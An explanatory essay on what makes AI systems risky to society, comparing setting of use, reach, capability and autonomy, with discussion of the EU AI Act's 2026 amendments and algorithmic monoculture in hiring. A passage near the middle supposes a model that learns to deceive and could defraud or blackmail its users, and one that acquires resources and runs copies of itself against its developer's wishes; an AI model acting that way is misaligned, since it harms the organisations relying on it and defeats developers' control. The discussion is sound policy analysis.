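# Which Properties of an AI System Determine Its Risk to Society

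## What societal risk is, and how a property of a system could predict it

The societal risk of artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that it will harm many people at once or damage institutions that many people share, such as courts, welfare offices and power grids. Analysts describe this risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. As Shrader-Frechette noted in the encyclopedia article *Risk* (1998), societal risks tend to fall on people who never agreed to them, unlike the risk of a fatty diet, which a person more or less chooses.

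Some AI systems carry more of this risk than others, but people who study and regulate AI disagree about why. Some point to the setting in which an organisation uses a system or the number of people it reaches. Others point to how many tasks it can do and how hard those tasks are, or how much it does without a person's approval. Still others look at whether outsiders can find out how a system works and whether anyone is accountable for what it does.

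A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write and answer in ordinary language. A publisher and a welfare office might both buy access to the same model. The publisher uses it to write children's stories, and the welfare office uses it to rank benefit claims so that caseworkers handle the top ones first. The model has the same abilities and flaws in both places, but a bad ranking can leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a bad story only disappoints a child. No property of the model alone can explain this difference, though a property of the model may well explain why it is more dangerous than a weaker one.

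### Models and systems

A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the model together with its interface, tools, safeguards and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The publisher and the welfare office therefore run different systems built on the same model. The publisher's system might include a filter for frightening content, while the welfare office's might connect to its claims database. Many safeguards are part of the system rather than the model, so someone who downloads a model can build a new system without them.

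A task-specific AI does one defined job, such as scoring loan applications. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose even though it cannot hold a conversation, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to a variety of tasks. The two categories can also overlap in one product, as in the welfare office's system, which has a single task but contains a general-purpose model. Much of the disagreement about whether "narrow" or "general" AI is riskier depends on how people classify such cases.

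### What risk analysts mean by risk

The word "risk" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with smoking. It can mean an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, the cause of such an event, such as smoking, or a probability, such as the chance that smoking shortens a smoker's life. Someone who calls autonomy "a risk" means a cause, while someone who calls the risk "low" means a quantity. "Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that come from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

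For the quantity, the usual starting point is Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario sᵢ has a probability pᵢ and an amount of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

To get a single number, one multiplies each probability by its damage and adds up the results:

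expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The EU AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to reduce risk to a single number. A fault with a one in ten chance each year of harming 100 people and a catastrophe with a one in 100,000 chance each year of harming a million both have an expected harm of ten people a year, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred to keep the full curve, which shows the probability of damage at or above each level.

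They also responded to critics of an early nuclear reactor safety study, who complained that any analysis leaves out some scenarios because the list never ends. They proposed adding a category for all the scenarios nobody had thought of and estimating its probability like that of any other category. This category may be small for a loan-scoring tool, but it could contain most of the scenarios for a model that customers use in ways its developer never planned.

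Expected harm is little help in deciding where to intervene, so researchers on natural disasters break risk into parts. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office (UNISDR, 2015), treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is who or what it could affect, and vulnerability is how badly they would be hurt. If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. With a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the people and buildings nearby, and vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans.

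Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, applied this scheme to AI as a way to break expected harm into parts, not as a rival definition. For a tool that detects skin cancer, their main concern is the hazard, since a wrong diagnosis can be fatal. Software that picks videos and advertisements on large platforms does less damage per person, but its exposure is enormous. For robots that keep older people company or help teach autistic children, the main concern is the users' vulnerability.

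Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose the language model goes wrong 2% of the time in both jobs. The publisher sends a million stories a year, each to one child, and the welfare office ranks 100,000 claimants. Then 20,000 children get an unsuitable story and 2,000 claimants wrongly drop down the queue. The publisher's errors affect ten times as many people because its exposure is ten times higher. The stories are still the smaller risk if a delayed payment is more than ten times as bad as an unsuitable story, which it surely is for a household without savings.

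### Where each property enters

Each of the disputed properties acts on a different part of this sum.

| Property | What it changes | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Hazard: the number of different things that can go wrong | The same model could also draft refusal letters, or help a fraudster forge documents |
| Capability | Hazard: how often the system fails, and how much damage a misuser could do with it | A better model ranks more accurately and forges more convincingly |
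| Reach | Exposure | Ten more offices adopt the model |
| Setting of use | Vulnerability and severity | Claimants depend on the payment |
| Autonomy | The chance that someone stops an error before it does harm | The system suspends payments without asking a caseworker |
| Transparency, explainability and accountability | How soon people detect harm, and how much of it they repair | A claimant learns the reason for a decision and appeals |

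Generality is the simplest of these properties. Zanotti and colleagues call language models "multi-hazard systems" because they fail in different ways in different applications, and their flexibility also makes them easier to misuse. A customer can remove much of this risk by restricting the model to one job, so it matters whether a claim about generality is about the model or the system that uses it.

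Capability can raise or lower risk, as the table suggests, and it is easy to mistake for risk itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates of AI risk mostly measure what models can do. A capability score is a proxy for hazard, which is harder to measure. The score often leaves out what attackers would do, which targets they would choose and the exact steps by which the model would lead to harm.

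Reach also differs from exposure, because it counts only the people who use a model directly. In the welfare office those are perhaps a few hundred caseworkers, while the people exposed are 100,000 claimants who may never learn that the model exists. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) point out that the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who bear it may all be different. Vulnerability varies just as much from case to case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, collected separate vulnerability ratings for seven kinds of actor and fourteen sectors.

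Autonomy affects how likely an error is to cause harm. A system acting alone would wrongly delay all 2,000 claimants, but caseworkers who reviewed every ranking and caught three errors in four would reduce that number to 500. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, pose heightened risks because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. The report also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, so caseworkers may catch fewer than three errors in four.

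Transparency and accountability fit less well into the three-part scheme, since much of their effect comes after something has gone wrong. An appeal that restores a payment within a week doesn't change the number of errors, which stays at 2,000, but it makes each one much less harmful. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) accounts for this by adding a fourth component, response. Some companies include detection in the risk score. One AI provider's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), multiplies likelihood by severity and by observability, so a fault that is hard to notice counts as a bigger risk than an obvious one. Kaplan and Garrick had already counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger from it. By that reasoning, disclosure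 can lower risk even when the system stays the same, provided it reaches somebody who can act on it.

### Cause, predictor and trigger

Arguments about the riskiest property often mix up three questions that can have different answers: which property causes harm, which property predicts it, and which property a law should use as its trigger, the fact that brings a system or company under a legal duty.

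A property can predict harm without causing it. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) mentions price as a property that might correlate with safety without causing it. Suppose expensive systems do more damage than cheap ones because the buyers who can afford them are banks, hospitals and governments, which use them for important decisions. Price would then predict harm, and an inspector who knew nothing else about the systems should inspect the expensive ones first. But a law that halved prices would not make any system safer, and it would probably lead to wider use.

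Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, draw the same line for policy in general. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. A policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. In their notation a decision X₀ has a payoff π, which also depends on an outcome Y such as rain, and the effect of changing the decision is:

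dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct payoff of the decision, which can be calculated from a good forecast of Y. The second term contains the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that requires knowledge of causes. Umbrellas do not change the weather, so the second term is zero for the umbrella. The first term is zero for the rain dance, because the dance pays off only if it brings rain. Kleinberg and colleagues count the targeting of health inspections among the umbrella problems, and choosing which AI systems to audit first seems similar. Whether to require a caseworker's approval before a system stops anyone's payments is a rain-dance problem, because the rule helps only if approval prevents errors.

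Harm seldom has a single cause. In the welfare office, the model misjudged a claim, a manager decided to rely on the model, and perhaps nobody checked. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* and sorted them by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with most of the rest unclear or the product of both. They acknowledge that this division simplifies how people and machines interact. Their database does not record how likely or severe the risks are, so it cannot show which causes matter most.

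A property that triggers regulation must let a company tell precisely and easily whether the law covers it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) adds that the definition should cover neither too many systems nor too few. A property can be an important cause of harm and still be a poor trigger because nobody can measure it in time. Stand-ins such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, are attractive because they avoid this problem, but companies may learn to get around them. For example, if the law used price, sellers would find ways to charge less up front.

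### From a long list of properties to five groups

The 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues begins with ten candidate properties that earlier researchers had linked to safety or strongly suspected were linked to it. Four are internal to the system: whether people can interpret its goals and behaviour, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself. Four more concern the influence of its surroundings, including whether the system can reach its own code through them and whether an operator can halt it. The remaining two are whether it has a physical body, such as a robot hand, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm, as they would if it helped to run an energy grid.

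The survey then adds eight broader families of characteristics that might matter, including types of interaction and types of motivation. Most families have several subdivisions. One sorts systems by the tasks they take on, from a disposable system that does one task once to general systems with no fixed set of tasks.

The survey was meant to guide research and design, and its gaps reflect that. It sets aside malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly. By its own account, it does not fully cover performance, autonomy and generality, and its ten known characteristics do not include the number of people a system reaches. Schuett found its categories convincing but did not adopt them, because a lawmaker needs properties that can serve in a legal definition. He used three properties instead: how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do.

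A division into five groups works better than either for comparing the positions in the public debate: setting of use; reach; generality and capability; autonomy and access to other systems; and transparency, explainability and accountability. Each has serious defenders and affects a different part of risk, so evidence can in principle distinguish between them. Most of the ten known characteristics fit into one of the groups. For example, reliance on a system to prevent harm belongs under setting of use, and an operator's power to halt it belongs under autonomy. A system's model of itself does not fit well in any group. It may matter a good deal to engineers, but it is hard to see how an inspector would check for one.

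## The case that the setting of use decides the risk

People who put the setting of use first argue that nobody can estimate a model's risk without specifying the job, the decision and the people it affects. The publisher and the welfare office use the same model, but no single risk estimate would be right for both. Safety engineers have worked on this principle since about 1950, and the European Union built most of its AI Act on it.

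### How safety engineers think about setting

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it has to touch frail people who may move without warning, so its makers would limit the force it can apply and take great care over the control software. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone works on it and switch it on again from a safe distance. An engineer who knew only the robot's design could not say which of these safeguards it needs.

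For this reason engineers write safety cases, which set out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to do a particular job in a "defined operating environment". For a self-driving car, the environment includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. If the environment changes, the argument may no longer hold. McDermid and colleagues would assess whether a car that drives safely in France would also be safe in Germany by checking details such as whether the road signs have the same meanings and sizes. Size matters because it affects how far away the car can detect a sign.

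Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go, and the car industry has a standard for this. One of the three researchers advised on the assessment of a flat electric motor for vehicles. A carmaker might fit one at every wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or use motors for the rear wheels only. Analysing all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. Yet a motor has only a handful of possible positions, whereas nobody could list all the jobs customers might give a language model.

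Even a tool with one job can work well in testing and poorly in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of software from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, in which case the doctor hardly needed the warning. The design was as much at fault as the setting, but the internal tests did not reveal the problem.

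### Why one task is easier to test than many

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that the setting of use matters even more for general-purpose models. Unlike the builders of a task-specific system, the builders of a general-purpose model mostly do not know from the start what it will be used for.

The developers of a loan-scoring tool collect past applications, note which borrowers repaid, and train the tool to predict repayment. They keep some applications out of the training and later compare the tool's predictions with whether those borrowers repaid. This test directly measures what the tool is for, and its scope is limited because the tool will only ever receive loan applications. Another tester who uses the same applications and the same measure should get the same result. Testers can also compare errors between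 groups, for example to see whether the tool turns down reliable borrowers from one part of town more often than from another.

Developers train a language model on a general task, such as predicting missing words in text, so there is no obvious job to test. Evaluators instead measure general abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Customers also change a model's behaviour with instructions and extra training, sometimes so much that it behaves very differently in two jobs that look the same.

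So far this argument is about measurement, and a model that is hard to test could still be dangerous in every application. Wang and colleagues therefore also need to claim that the harms themselves differ between applications. Tools for hiring, credit and tenant screening all help someone make decisions about people. They raise the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one law can reasonably cover them all.

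The applications of a general-purpose model have no such common purpose. For children's stories, the concerns are unsuitable content and authors' rights. A law firm that drafts documents with the model has to worry about invented facts and its clients' secrets, and a software company has to worry about security holes in the code. According to Wang and colleagues, the features these applications share tend to be technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and neither corresponds to any particular harm. They conclude that rules aimed at models will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A size limit, for example, would apply to all three products but would not protect the law firm's clients' secrets.

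People who judge risk by the setting of use may underrate what the applications have in common. A model that tends to invent facts can mislead a lawyer, a patient and a benefit claimant alike, and this tendency is a flaw in behaviour rather than a matter of size. A developer who reduced it would make many products safer at once, though how much safer would depend on the product, since an invented fact does little damage in a children's story.

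### What a model cannot know

Another argument concerns misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

The main example offered for this view is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or file. Suppose a user asks a model to write to an employee that a project deadline has moved and that she should open the attached schedule. A manager might well send this email, but it is an attack if the attachment contains a virus. The model never sees the attachment, so it cannot distinguish the two requests and must either help both users or refuse both. To ensure that the model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails. If, for example, one such request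 in 10,000 came from a fraudster, refusing them all would block 9,999 ordinary requests for every attack it stopped.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two other examples of risk that depends on the setting of use. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist has to ask are about general biology, so a model could avoid helping him entirely only by refusing to help with any bioengineering. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the impact of false information.

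Proponents of this view would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The company that hosts a model can also review accounts afterwards. A reviewer who sees hundreds of requests from one customer, and perhaps the attack that followed, has far more information than a model that must answer a single request on the spot.

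Safeguards that ignore context can also hinder defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a cyberattack accidentally launched by users of a closed model, one whose developer keeps control of it. Safeguards prevented other closed models from helping against the attack, and an openly available model helped instead. The letter is not neutral, since it argues for open models, but it describes the kind of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted.

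Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They first included sexual images of adults who have not consented, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person consented and can only refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that acceptable, but they would not accept a model that refused to write any emails. On this account, whether a safeguard belongs in the model depends partly on how much legitimate use it would block.

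The essay is mainly about misuse, and it describes its argument as weaker for accidents and bias. It accepts that studying the model itself makes sense when the concern is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied within months in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting. He wrote that finding the best place for a measure takes careful judgement, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other do not help.

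The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless. O'Keefe asks where people can usefully intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask what makes a request harmful. Good brakes prevent accidents on every road, but a mountain pass is still more dangerous than a car park. O'Keefe's point seems right, but it doesn't show that the model determines how much risk there is.

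Some safeguards belong neither to the model nor to the setting of use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reviews the protections that developers now cite in their safety claims, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous answers. The developer can run a classifier for every customer, whatever the setting. The review criticizes Google DeepMind and xAI for disclosing very little about theirs, which means outsiders can't easily tell how much protection such programs give.

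### Rules for uses instead of models

Wang and colleagues' main recommendation is that regulators write rules about applications and their consequences rather than about how a system works. A rule based on computing power could exclude a program that spreads misinformation with little computation, yet cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot. Companies can also design around a technical definition, as seed producers did in Europe. EU law on genetically modified crops covered those made with recombinant DNA, a method of splicing genes, so producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be as risky or riskier.

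They would allow technical triggers only as a last resort, when rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Their examples include AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, where a penalty after the event would come too late. Another is requiring image generators to include a filter against sexual images of real people.

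They also want regulators to look at the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm, since AI may be only one of them. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to genetic data, a live pathogen, and its growth, testing and release. At each step, regulators would ask what holds people back, which existing rules depend on that obstacle, and whether AI removes it. Controls on laboratories and dangerous materials should still work if a model supplies only knowledge, but they lose much of their value if it finds a way to make a weapon from materials that anyone can buy.

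Wang and colleagues make a large concession in the last-resort clause, where they accept that for some of the worst harms, regulators cannot wait to see how people use a model. They are therefore defending the setting of use as the normal basis for regulation, but not the only one.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems by use

The AI Act is an example of a law based on use. It sorts AI systems mainly by their purpose, though it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

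A company first checks Article 5, which bans certain practices. The original eight bans include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people to cause serious harm, and reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Most of the bans apply to what a person or company does with a system, and the same software may be legal in another setting.

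If no ban applies, the company checks whether the system is a regulated product or part of one. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Second, the law must require an outside body to assess that product before it goes on sale. Software that stops a lift when something blocks the door could be high-risk under this rule, but software that picks the music in the lift would not be.

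A system outside these products is still high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. It lists particular uses within each area, such as marking exams, scoring credit applications or deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

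The company can then check whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter
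- do preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or finances.

The welfare office cannot use this exemption if its system ranks claims by each claimant's income and history, because that is profiling. Otherwise the system might qualify, since it only ranks claims and caseworkers still decide them. Lawyers could also dispute whether the system is on the Annex III list at all, which depends on whether ranking claims counts as evaluating who is eligible. The publisher's story generator is not on the list, although it contains the same model.

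The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Wang and colleagues note that an organisation that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. If the welfare office itself turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding claims, it could take on these duties.

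### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several dates.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
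| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

As a public authority, the welfare office may have longer. It and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply if the system is on the market before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly. The lawmakers blamed the delays on technical standards that were not ready and on national authorities that governments had been slow to set up. Sorting systems by use seems to be easier and faster than working out what each kind of system must do to comply. The delay also means that nobody can yet say from experience whether the high-risk rules reduce harm.

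The amendments also narrowed the high-risk category. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the European Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machines. The Commission wanted to let companies that use the Article 6(3) exemption skip the public register. According to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and member states refused, so these companies must still register, though with less paperwork.

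At the same time, the lawmakers added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A user breaks the rules only by using a system to produce such material. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant to produce it, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

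This second test for providers also considers the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". The law therefore now regulates the technology itself for a kind of content that even Narayanan and Kapoor wanted models to refuse to produce. Because a model cannot recognise consent, providers of systems meant for making intimate images must distribute those systems in a way that lets users collect and prove the consent of the person shown. This safeguard operates outside the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended for misuse in general.

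### Where the argument runs into trouble

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) agree that calling safety a property of a model is often unhelpful. But they oppose regulating the most advanced AI mainly according to how it is used, and would rather regulate the large companies that develop it.

One of their objections is that lawmakers cannot list the important uses in advance. General-purpose models keep gaining abilities, and some may make possible scientific, commercial or military activities that do not exist yet. Most legislators are generalists with little time to follow the technology. The new European bans support this objection. The original 2024 Act did not ban apps that undress people in photographs, and lawmakers added the ban only after such apps had spread. But they could add it without rewriting the rest of the law, and the Commission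 can extend the Annex III list. Lawmakers can update a list of uses, but this update took more than two years, and the people in the pictures had already been harmed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules about use can cover far too much. Their example is HB 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. Anything that could have such an effect counted as a "decision," including small choices leading up to the final one. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed laws on the same basic pattern.

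Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The business might therefore have to write an impact assessment just for posting it, or for asking a language model to help with the job description. The business would also face technical questions about these systems that AI researchers would struggle to answer. Some companies might give up on AI, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a serious loss because they expect much of its benefit to come from many people trying out new uses.

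Their example fits a larger employer better because, by their own account, the bill exempted companies that the federal government classes as small businesses. It is also less trivial than it looks. An algorithm that shows engineering jobs mostly to men can exclude women before anyone has applied, and the AI Act deliberately includes systems for placing targeted job advertisements in its high-risk list. Using AI to help word a job description is a better example of a use that hardly anyone would want to regulate. Europe's narrower list and the Article 6(3) exemption should exclude many such cases, so the problem may lie more in the Texas bill's definition of a decision than in regulation by use. Defining high-risk uses well still takes a great deal of legal detail, and companies will argue about the definitions.

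Critics' most serious objection is that some dangers arise while a developer is still training a model. A model that learns to deceive people can carry that tendency into every product that contains it. A hospital or bank using such a product has little chance of noticing the tendency, and the model may even defraud or blackmail it. It makes little sense to hold users responsible for preventing this.

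Those who think the setting decides the risk can answer part of this objection. A deceptive model could do more damage with access to a bank's payment system than in an app for children's stories, so the setting still affects how bad the outcome would be. McDermid and colleagues extend the argument to models that can acquire resources and run extra copies of themselves, an ability that Google DeepMind treats as a warning sign. They point out that such a model might use its resources to make pictures of cats or to look for signs of cancer, so its benefit or risk depends on the application. That is hard to accept for a model that acquires resources against its developer's wishes, because then nobody has chosen the application.

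The principle could also extend to the developer's own laboratory, treating its staff, computers and secrets as a setting, but the AI Act does not apply it this way. Annex III does not mention AI laboratories, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market.

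## The case that the number of people reached decides the risk

Regulators who classify AI by use assess one application at a time, so they can miss a harm that is tiny in each conversation but recurs in millions of them. For example, a language model might keep making the nurses in its stories women and the engineers men. One such story does a child no noticeable harm, and lawmakers are unlikely to list bedtime stories as a high-risk use, but the effect could be considerable if half the children in a country grew up with such stories. People who put reach first therefore consider how many people use a model before they consider its purpose.

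### How small biases could add up

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) made this case in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They define reach by direct users, the people who give a model an input and get a response. This excludes people who unknowingly read an article written by a model and people whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If such people counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

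On this view, a chatbot influences which facts and arguments its users see, and this gradually changes what they know or believe. The change in one person may be trivial, but when millions of people use the same model, the changes add up to an effect on society. For example, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, treat American customs as the norm, or give misleading answers about climate change.

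The argument works only if the errors are in the same direction. A million people who ask the same model about climate change may all get the same error, whereas if they asked their neighbours, some neighbours would exaggerate the problem and others would play it down, so many of the errors would cancel out.

Any reasonably good language model can have such biases, and ordinary use by people with no malicious intent is enough to spread them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not help, because these users aren't making any.

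Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so its harms are probably less severe than those people fear from the most capable models. But they think the harms from reach are far more likely. Experts disagree about the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, whereas the risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use these models. They infer this from the models' biases and many users, without measuring any actual harm, which leaves open how much a biased answer changes what people believe.

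### Counting a model's users

The AI Act already makes reach one of the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission can decide that a general-purpose model poses such a risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. In deciding, it must consider whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

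That is a low bar for a popular model. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. The figure is worldwide and covers all its models, but a single model would pass the mark if just 0.5% of those businesses, all in the EU, used it. Passing the mark is not decisive, because the Commission also weighs other criteria. The Act's definition of systemic risk also focuses on high-impact capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mediocre model can be risky because it is popular.

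A count of businesses is also a poor measure of the number of people. Röttger and colleagues would count people directly. For an app, they suggest counting the registered users who send a model more than a certain number of requests in a month. The minimum should be above one, to leave out people who only tried the app once, but low enough to include casual users. If an app does not require registration, its operator would count the network addresses that requests come from, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

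Counting is harder when customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The model's provider can count the accounts, but one account may belong to a company with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore also require the operators of apps built on the API to report their users. If the children's publisher had 200,000 readers using its story app, the provider would report one API customer and the publisher would report 200,000 users. The total would wrongly include the publisher, but one extra user makes little difference.

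They reject two easier ways to count a model's users. Downloads and mentions on social media measure how popular a model is, not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys fail because people may know they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model, let alone which version, answers them.

Under their proposal, providers would send the regulator a monthly file with the user count for each model, and the regulator would add up each model's counts across providers. Only providers with enough users, probably thousands, would have to report. A second threshold, probably in the millions, would determine when a model's reach counts towards its systemic risk. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people use each model.

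OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, up from 900 million in late February. But ChatGPT combines several models, so the total does not show how many people each one reaches.

Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of a reach criterion would outweigh its drawbacks. The criterion would burden providers of weaker models and might distract regulators from dangerous capabilities. Arguments about bias are also politically contentious. Some duties that follow from a systemic-risk label, such as protecting a model from theft, would not address bias, though a general duty to assess and document risks could cover it.

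### When many organisations share one model

Reach can also matter when organisations share a model. An employer who wrongly rejects a good applicant does limited harm if the next employer judges her independently. If both use the same screening tool, they will probably both reject her for the same reason. Researchers call this shared use of one model algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease. They use the term outcome homogenization when the same people get the same bad result everywhere.

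Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their errors independently, all three employers will reject an average of 8 people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%). If the employers share one tool that treats each applicant the same way every time, all three will reject the same 200 people (20%).

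| Wrongful rejections per person | Three independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 people | 0 people |
| Two | 96 people | 0 people |
| Three | 8 people | 200 people |

Both columns add up to 600 wrongful rejections, so an auditor who checked each employer separately would find no difference. With the shared tool, more people avoid rejection entirely, but 200 qualified people are rejected by all three employers instead of 8. That is worse if a third rejection hurts more than a first, as it does when it leaves someone without a job.

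Most of the early research on this was theoretical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) modelled firms that choose between their own rankings of applicants and a more accurate ranking from a shared vendor. It found that the firms may hire weaker applicants if they all choose the vendor's ranking. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that sharing components, such as training data, is enough to make systems fail the same people more often.

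*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test on real screening decisions. It studied pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants by how they played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The company's records covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Pymetrics trained models for particular jobs but reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt several applications.

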